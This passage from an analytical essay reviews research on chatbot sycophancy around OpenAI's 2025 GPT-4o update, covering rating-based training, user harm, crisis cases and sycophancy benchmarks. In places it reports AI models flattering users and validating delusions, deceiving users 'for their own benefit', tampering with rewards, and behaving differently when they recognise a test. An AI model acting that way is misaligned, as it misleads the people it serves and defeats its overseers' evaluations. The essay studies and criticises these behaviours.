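A developer can also make a model more sycophantic while trying to make it pleasant. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations. They had each of the chatbot's answers rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's service.

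The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, and training for warmth added 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without any personal remark.

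Several checks suggest that warmth, and not simply extra training, caused the additional errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. The researchers also trained two models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Using a system prompt to make a model warm also raised errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

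The rewriting is a possible weakness, because the warmer answers may have lost caveats or softened corrections despite the instructions. If so, the models learned to be less careful as well as warmer, and the cold versions wouldn't reveal this. The abstract's headline range, an increase of 10 to 30 points, also needs some care, because it is well above the 7.4-point average for questions without personal remarks. The version published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), repeats that range under a more cautious title.

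This experiment doesn't test the thumbs signal, because nobody rated any answers for approval, but it does suggest a link between that signal and sycophancy. If users give more thumbs-ups to warm answers, training on their ratings will make a model warmer, and a warmer model may agree more often with false beliefs. Some of GPT-4o's earlier flattery could also have come from the Model Behavior team's work on ChatGPT's tone.

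Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar side effect when a language model gave the scores. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness guide rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony guide rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

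Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with reinforcement learning on 20 values. For each value, they trained one version with a guide that emphasised it and another with a guide that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the versions that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, and their opposites in 36.9%. The difference had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points. A version trained with a neutral judge reached 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points compared with neutral training.

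The researchers had also picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Of another 20 values chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. A developer could therefore increase sycophancy by accident through a badly written scoring guide, but this experiment can't show how often that happens.

### User profiles and memory

Giving a model information about a user can make it more agreeable without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, all written to elicit unwarranted agreement. They then repeated the messages with a one-paragraph profile of the user just before each one. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

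The increase varied widely by model. Claude 4.6 Opus almost never agreed inappropriately, and its rate rose by only 0.3 points, while GPT-4o Mini's rose by 21.4. GPT-4o's rate went from about 28% to 46%.

The profile made little difference unless it described the user. A long conversation about science and mathematics reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, and when it came between the matching profile and the user's message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points. Long conversations full of personal material raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points without any profile, even when they came from a different invented user.

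These results make memory a more plausible contributor to the April flattery, since GPT-4o was among the models most affected by a profile. But memory could explain a change in April only if the update gave the model more personal information or made it respond more strongly to what it had. OpenAI may also be right that memory had no broad effect, because the researchers wrote their test messages around each invented user's weak points, and real memories are less complete and often irrelevant to the question. The researchers think their figures probably overstate the effect in normal use. But they also cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which context from real users often increased agreement, so the effect isn't limited to invented users.

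### Does rewarded flattery lead to worse conduct?

Some researchers worry that a model rewarded for flattery may go on to do worse things for reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, published in June 2024 by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, studied whether sycophancy could lead to reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that sets its reward. Williams and colleagues write that the experiment relied on a carefully designed series of training tasks and found reward tampering only in very rare cases. The experiment is therefore evidence that sycophancy can lead to reward tampering under special conditions, but only weak evidence that this would happen in a product like ChatGPT.

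Experiments that Williams and colleagues published five months later partly tested this with more ordinary rewards. Harmful behaviour that a model learned in one situation consistently carried over to related ones, for example from one kind of therapy chat to another, and often to quite different tasks. But these behaviours were all ways of getting better ratings from a user, and the researchers did not test whether the models would tamper with the training process. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, in which models that had learned to exploit rewards that researchers had deliberately made faulty on some tasks did the same on others.

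Williams and colleagues asked a model trained on therapy chats to think in a private scratchpad before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful encouragement as good for the user, even if it had to misread the user's situation to do so. Quite often it was willing to deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", which is slightly different from deliberate scheming. In a few cases, though, the model stated harmful aims without any such excuse. The researchers warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, so it can't establish whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

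## Do the answers people rate highly serve them well?

In experiments, participants rated personal advice more highly when it made them more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise, even in imagined disputes where outsiders had sided against them.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, endorse what people have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' average rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points.

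The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, 47% endorsed it. A typical model gave about 1,430 such replies, so it clearly endorsed roughly a tenth of the harmful actions.

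Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how endorsement affects the person who receives it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

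The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale. All the effects were statistically significant.

| Participants' rating | Imagined disputes (804 people) | Imagined disputes (801 people) | Real disputes (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
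| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Discussing a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot made people about 10% less willing to make amends and about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. This fits the voting data from Chatbot Arena, where users preferred unwarranted agreement most strongly on moral and personal matters.

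The imagined disputes are the better test of whether flattery misleads people, because outsiders had already judged who was at fault. Nobody had judged the real disputes, and some of those participants may have been right not to back down. The live experiment shows that a chatbot's agreement changes how people see their own conduct, but not how often the change was a mistake.

The effects also depend on the comparison. The critical replies disapproved of what the user had done, and the study included no balanced reply. The researchers found that people often took "neutral" answers as support. Some of the gap may therefore exist because criticism made people less confident, and the effects of a balanced answer would probably differ less from those of a flattering one.

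Most of the outcomes are intentions that people reported straight after a single conversation. The study did not follow participants to see whether they apologised. Its closest measure of behaviour was an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After critical advice, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

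Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies in one experiment and found that a warm, human-sounding style did not significantly change how far the replies swayed people's judgement. In another experiment, they varied the stated source. Participants trusted a reply more when they believed a person had written it, but the sycophantic version swayed them just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

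### How Claude's users rated potentially harmful conversations

The scores in those experiments came from paid participants filling in a questionnaire. Thumbs ratings come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, and Anthropic has studied how these relate to possible harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user of its chatbot Claude, meaning that they could leave the person with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of crowdworkers' choices.)

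To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, rating each from "none" to "severe" on all three risks. Anthropic puts the rate of severe risk at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

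Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, well ahead of inventing facts. In some of the severe cases, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users then tended to build on each confirmation.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This pattern held for all three risks and across subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect generous ratings for conversations about relationships.

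Ratings were more mixed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. They were below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average.

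Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They identified false beliefs partly through remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people make. Even so, the contrast shows that a developer can hope to learn from ratings mainly about harms that users recognize, since a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful for the help.

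The finding about risky conversations has a different weakness because the category is broad. It includes people who regularly ask Claude what they should do or whether they behaved badly and get a direct answer. Some of them may have given a thumbs-up because the answer was good. The study has no record of how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Each rating also applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which part the user liked. The automatic grading was also fairly coarse. It came within one level of a human's grade more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels.

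Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would show the same preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the highest-scoring ones using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that developers can collect broader feedback to avoid the strong bias towards disempowering answers that raw thumbs ratings seem to have, although this reward model did not discourage those answers either.

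### Heavy use and well-being

OpenAI chose the April update partly because people who tried it were more likely to come back each day. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had begun to study the separate question of whether coming back is good for people.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, collected 4,076 survey responses from people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, 1,743 of them from very heavy users. The heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to regard ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of either group did. They also used automatic classifiers to detect emotional content in conversations, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely had such conversations. Emotional content appeared regularly only for roughly the top tenth, and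 for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

The same group ran a four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people, 981 of whom finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

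People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more compulsive use. In regressions, the coefficient for daily time was 0.10 for emotional dependence, 0.04 for compulsive use, 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socialising. Most participants did little more than the minimum. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

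These results don't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because participants decided how long to talk. Someone who went through a break-up during the month might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT for company. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season could also explain the fall.

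Random assignment allows a causal comparison between the three versions of the chatbot. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, so the engaging design probably increased use. For the same amount of use, both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though these advantages faded among people who used the chatbot for longer. Adjusting for use makes this comparison less reliable, because the version people received affected how much they used it. An appealing design that increases use is therefore not always worse for people.

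The trial did not compare flattering answers with candid ones, so it can't show whether sycophancy contributed to the outcomes. But whatever the cause, the people who used ChatGPT most were doing worst on average, so OpenAI has reason to be careful with usage figures such as the daily return rate, where their visits count as a success.

### Crisis cases, estimates and lawsuits

The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. In their Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and it told a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension. Some of the people who found that ChatGPT agreed with whatever they said came back every day, for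 many hours at a time.

Case reports like these can show that ChatGPT encouraged people's delusions, but not how often this happens or whether a particular person would have become ill anyway.

By late November 2025, OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had sued in August. According to the Times, ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It later reported that a court had grouped several mental-health cases about ChatGPT in a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The claims that ChatGPT caused or contributed to these deaths are allegations, and neither the number of suits nor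 their grouping makes them more likely to be true.

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

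These figures could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that a system for detecting something so rare will flag many people by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would amount to 0.05% of users. It will also miss some people who are ill. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

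More importantly, the estimates count people who show signs of distress, whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or had no effect. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI would find many in a mental health crisis even if the chatbot were harmless.

Nobody can attribute these harms to the April update, which lasted only a few days. The Times describes people whose conversations continued through the spring and summer of 2025, across more than one version of GPT-4o. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. OpenAI published its estimates in late October, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. The cases are relevant to the April update only because they suggest that a chatbot can badly harm some people while they keep choosing to use it.

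### How ratings miss harm

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they have followed it. Someone who sends a message the chatbot drafted may never go back to change the rating if the message ends the relationship. OpenAI's promise in April 2025 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could help with harms like this, because users eventually notice them. It would help much less with false beliefs that keep users satisfied.

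The people who click may also differ from everyone else. Anthropic cautions that those who rate Claude may not be typical of its users, and that they probably rate conversations that stood out as very good or very bad. Suppose that 90,000 people find a chatbot's flattery mildly annoying and 10,000 love it. If 1% of the annoyed people press thumbs-down and 10% of the delighted ones press thumbs-up, the developer receives 900 complaints and 1,000 compliments. Approval then looks like 53%, although only 10% of users approve. (These numbers are invented.)

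The group of users who rate answers can also change over time. Among Claude conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why, but one possible explanation they suggest is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people click to complain. Emotional conversations would then make up a larger share of the feedback even if people were having no more of them. A developer that trained on such ratings could unintentionally give more weight to users' emotional reactions.

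Average thumbs ratings, like average return rates, can hide rare but severe harm. If an update raised the thumbs-up rate from 80% to 81% for nearly everyone but harmed 0.07% of users so badly that they all pressed thumbs-down, the overall rate would still rise to 80.9%.

Improvements that prevent rare harm are just as hard to see in an average. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between answers with and without them. The feature didn't make ordinary answers worse, but a company that chose its updates by user preference alone would have had no reason to release it.

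### The case for giving people what they like

A company should still consider what its users like. Adults may reasonably want a warm chatbot, and many people valued GPT-4o for its warmth. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend, and some campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Someone who has had a miserable day may want comfort more than an assessment of where they went wrong, and if the chatbot's answer comforts them, a thumbs-up fairly reports a real benefit.

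OpenAI's staff were arguing about this question well before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, users of Replika, an AI companion app built on OpenAI's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

A company that overrides its users' ratings has to rely on another judgement, usually its own. It knows less about a user's life than the user does, and it has interests of its own. A company worried about lawsuits could make its chatbot so cautious that it refuses to comfort anyone or answer a direct question. Sharma and colleagues recognise this danger. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own values, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering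 them.

Outside judges are an imperfect replacement for users' ratings. Cheng and colleagues measured the models against votes on a Reddit forum. They accept that these votes may reflect the norms of a particular group, although their results held up when they used other judges. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade answers to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

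These are good arguments against a chatbot that lectures people, but they are weaker as a defence of training on thumbs ratings. Even if OpenAI defers to its users, it still has to decide how much their clicks should count against accuracy and safety. Users' ratings are also not always informed. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic chatbot was objective, so they were partly rating it highly for a quality it didn't have. A dispute also affects someone other than the user. The sycophantic replies were less likely to consider that person's point of view, and that person doesn't get to rate the conversation.

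A chatbot's tone is a separate matter from what it tells people. A chatbot that encourages someone who asked for encouragement respects their wishes, but one that would praise any business plan doesn't respect the wishes of someone who asks whether theirs is any good. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's verdict swayed people's judgement and its warm tone made no significant difference, so a developer could in principle combine a friendly manner with an honest assessment.

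By late 2025, OpenAI let users choose a ChatGPT personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This respects people's tastes better than imposing one tone on everyone, but only if the choice affects nothing else. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models they had trained to be warmer made more factual mistakes, so a user who picks a friendly personality might unknowingly get less accurate answers. To check this, OpenAI could ask every personality the same questions and publish how the answers differ.

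## Did the rollback end the problem?

The rollback replaced the April update with GG, the March version, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of the updates Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about. OpenAI kept it for its technical gains. On 29 April, OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". That was probably true compared with the April update, but OpenAI didn't mention that Altman had criticized GG too.

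OpenAI couldn't simply keep the better coding and drop the flattery, because both came from training the same model. It could have restored an even older version and accepted weaker mathematics for a while, but that might not have been enough. Altman received the puzzling emails from users in March, and GG didn't arrive in ChatGPT until the 27th, so some of those users may well have been talking to its predecessor. The restored model probably ran with the new system prompt, so it may have behaved somewhat better in May than in early April.

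### Tests after the rollback

In an informal check soon afterwards, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It replied that, taken literally, "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". This is better than the replies in the April screenshots, but it is a single answer to an easy question, since asking ChatGPT whether you are a god invites a denial. The user in the best-known screenshot had told it that they felt like one.

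In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked whether the rollback had ended the problem. He also wondered what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one before the launch, and feared that preventing such behaviour might be much harder than people assumed. At the end of July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also quoted the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who thought that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

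A larger test took place in June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of long, simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and two of its own. Claude also scored the results, nearly always without being told which model it was judging.

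Every model tested except OpenAI's o3 showed some sycophancy. Usually this meant too much praise and agreement, but all the models sometimes validated what looked like delusions. They typically disagreed at first and suggested that the user seek help, but became encouraging after a few turns if the user ignored this. In one conversation, the simulated user had come off an antipsychotic drug and believed that a friend could put out streetlights by walking under them. GPT-4.1 answered, "I'm honored to witness this moment of discovery, empowerment, and connection for you". This closely resembled the replies about medication that had embarrassed OpenAI in April, but came from a different model. Even o3 went along with a cancer patient who believed that their doctor was poisoning them, after the tester had told it to emphasise empathy.

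The researchers warn that their absolute scores mean little, because these depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. They also tested the models through OpenAI's programming interface, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and safety filters. We therefore can't judge from these results how sycophantic the restored version was for ordinary users. They are better evidence that the April update was an extreme case of a common fault. Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding problems with a rival's models, but Bowman and colleagues report that the extreme forms were especially common in two models, GPT-4.1 and their own Claude Opus 4.

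### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". In its part of the exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) claimed that GPT-5 showed "substantial improvements" in sycophancy.

Outside tests broadly support this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on its study of heavy users also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, but still did poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

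*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat interface, which is closer to what users see than the programming interface. GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic. It still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. The rate would presumably be lower in conversations about routine topics, such as a spreadsheet. GPT-5's average score for escalating a conversation was only 0.28, but the standard deviation across conversations was 0.44, which the paper interprets as a "long tail" of bad cases.

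They also found that GPT-5's behaviour was unstable. In early October they tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark that its creators had run in mid-August. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same, but GPT-5's showed "a complete reversal of behavior". A difference in method would probably have changed GPT-4o's results too, so it is more likely that OpenAI had altered GPT-5 between the two tests. This is uncertain because GPT-5 itself graded the October conversations. Still, the reversal is a reason to treat any sycophancy score as describing a model on a particular date, especially when a company updates its models under the same name.

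Schechner and colleagues report in the Journal that many users missed the warmth of the older model, GPT-4o, and that Altman restored it for paying subscribers. The people most attached to it could therefore keep using it if they paid.

OpenAI heard complaints in April that ChatGPT was too flattering and in August, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, that it was too cold. Different people may have complained each time, so the company couldn't determine from complaints alone how warm the chatbot should be. The August complaints also don't prove that people wanted flattery, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways.

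In October, OpenAI said further changes to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of answers that didn't fully comply with its mental health guidance by 65%. Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and used this to justify making ChatGPT friendlier again. The guidance covers far more than sycophancy, so the 65% figure doesn't show how much less GPT-5 flattered people.

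GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. By then, OpenAI had come under pressure to make the model's successors more popular.

### "Code Orange" and "code red"

Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring of 2025 and devoted more resources to it. A separate "Code Orange" in October had a goal of 5% more daily users. Nick Turley told staff that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users.

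A company can increase use without flattering anyone. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, wanted ChatGPT to become faster and more reliable, and users to discover its existing features. But HH had scored well in April on a closely related measure, so OpenAI needed to give its new sycophancy tests serious weight against the growth target.

Altman raised the pressure further in December with a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". As an example, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

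The Journal's reporters took this as a call to rely more on user feedback, including one-click ratings. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, goes further, writing that OpenAI was doing so "even if that means making its models more sycophantic". The published parts of the memo don't support that claim, since "better use" could include filtering out the ratings that reward flattery. But Altman's example favours the reporters' reading, because a model climbs LM Arena by winning more users' votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the site's voters favoured unwarranted agreement most on moral and personal questions, so training a chatbot to win their votes could do the most harm in personal conversations.

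Altman also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT mirror a user's tone. This carries a risk, because models tend to agree more with users when they have a profile of them.

OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, which implies that it was still using such feedback in December 2025. It didn't say how heavily it weighted the feedback, or whether it still used thumbs ratings for a separate reward signal, as it had in April. Its promises of 2 May did not rule out using these ratings.

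### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

Current models are still sycophantic in some tests, but it's hard to say how they compare with the GPT-4o of April 2025. Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways, and they can no longer test the April update because OpenAI withdrew it.

The broadest recent comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), gives some reassurance. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to a chatbot, or after talking to a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

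The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the reverse. The best explanation seems to be that the chatbot also gave people useful information they had overlooked, since it made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument. With that version, most of the benefit of talking to a chatbot disappeared, and people's choices were no longer measurably closer together than if they had decided alone.

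Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy. This comparison covered only first replies, so it would miss the worst validation Bowman and colleagues saw, which developed over several turns. *SPINE* (2026), a sycophancy test from September, measures how models respond to sustained pressure over many turns.

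The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that customers will always push companies towards more flattery. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues had found that people preferred a flattering chatbot, but they compared it with a critical one and asked about personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly flattering chatbot with a very flattering one, mostly on less personal decisions. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. If so, competition would tend to keep sycophancy near its current level. OpenAI's A/B test is some evidence against this, because users preferred HH to a version that was already sycophantic, although HH differed in other ways too.

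Anthropic publishes a sycophancy score for comparing its own models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) says the score covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and that an automated audit rates each model from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Over about 4,000 investigations per model, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60. The difference is small, and the paper gives no margin of error. A low average can also include some very bad cases. A model would score 1.60 if one conversation in 15 received a 10 and the rest received a 1, or if nearly all of them received a 1 or a 2. A developer would need to publish the distribution of scores to show that extreme flattery had become rare.

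The level of reasoning used in testing also matters. In its safety report on an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, OpenAI says it runs its safety evaluations, including those on mental health, at the lowest level of reasoning it offers. Most people use ChatGPT at such settings, so these tests should be more realistic than tests of a slower, more careful mode. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the only model that did not struggle with sycophancy was a reasoning model, though another reasoning model, o4-mini, did struggle.

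A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI added a warning on 9 September that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about alignment tests in general, but it also applies to tests for sycophancy. A model could criticise a bad business plan when it recognises the question as a test, but praise a similar plan in an ordinary conversation.

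### Which promises has OpenAI kept?

Some of OpenAI's promises are easy to check. It has introduced the choice of personalities it promised on 29 April 2025, and it has become more open about updates. The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 came with its own safety report. The Astra system card has a public change log, and one of OpenAI's additions expanded on the limitations of its tests. This is progress on the promise to explain known limitations. OpenAI also said on 2 May that it would announce even subtle changes, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has left any out.

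OpenAI has very probably added sycophancy tests, since it could hardly claim a substantial improvement in GPT-5 without measuring the behaviour. Verifying that a bad result can stop a launch is much harder, and would take a published threshold or a case in which OpenAI held back a model because it flattered people. In December 2025, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release. This resembles what happened with HH, but Schechner and colleagues don't say that anyone was worried about sycophancy, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its word.

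The promise to give hands-on testers more influence is also hard to check, because those decisions happen inside the company. OpenAI said only that it planned to use an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases", which is too vague to test. Its 29 April promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction would matter most for training, because it concerns what OpenAI rewards. To verify it, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI measures satisfaction over time and how much weight that measure gets relative to a thumbs-up given seconds after an answer.

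## Does the episode match what gradual AI failure stories predict?

The April update resembles the start of a gradual failure story, an account of how people could slowly lose control of AI without one decisive attack or accident. OpenAI trained and chose a model partly based on users' approval, and users preferred a version that gave them worse answers. But these stories also predict that people will become unable to notice or correct such problems, and in April users noticed within days and OpenAI reversed the update. Commentators seem to have rarely or never compared the episode with the best-known gradual failure stories by name, so the stories' predictions need checking one at a time.

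### Two accounts of gradual failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects machine learning to make society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, at the expense of goals that aren't. He argues that catastrophe probably won't come from a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise.

Christiano's first example is an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages, see which ones work and use those more. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because nobody can tell within a few days whether his choice helped create the society he wants. Trial and error can therefore teach a machine to persuade Bob, but not to advise him well. He draws the same contrast between raising people's reported satisfaction with life and helping them live good lives.

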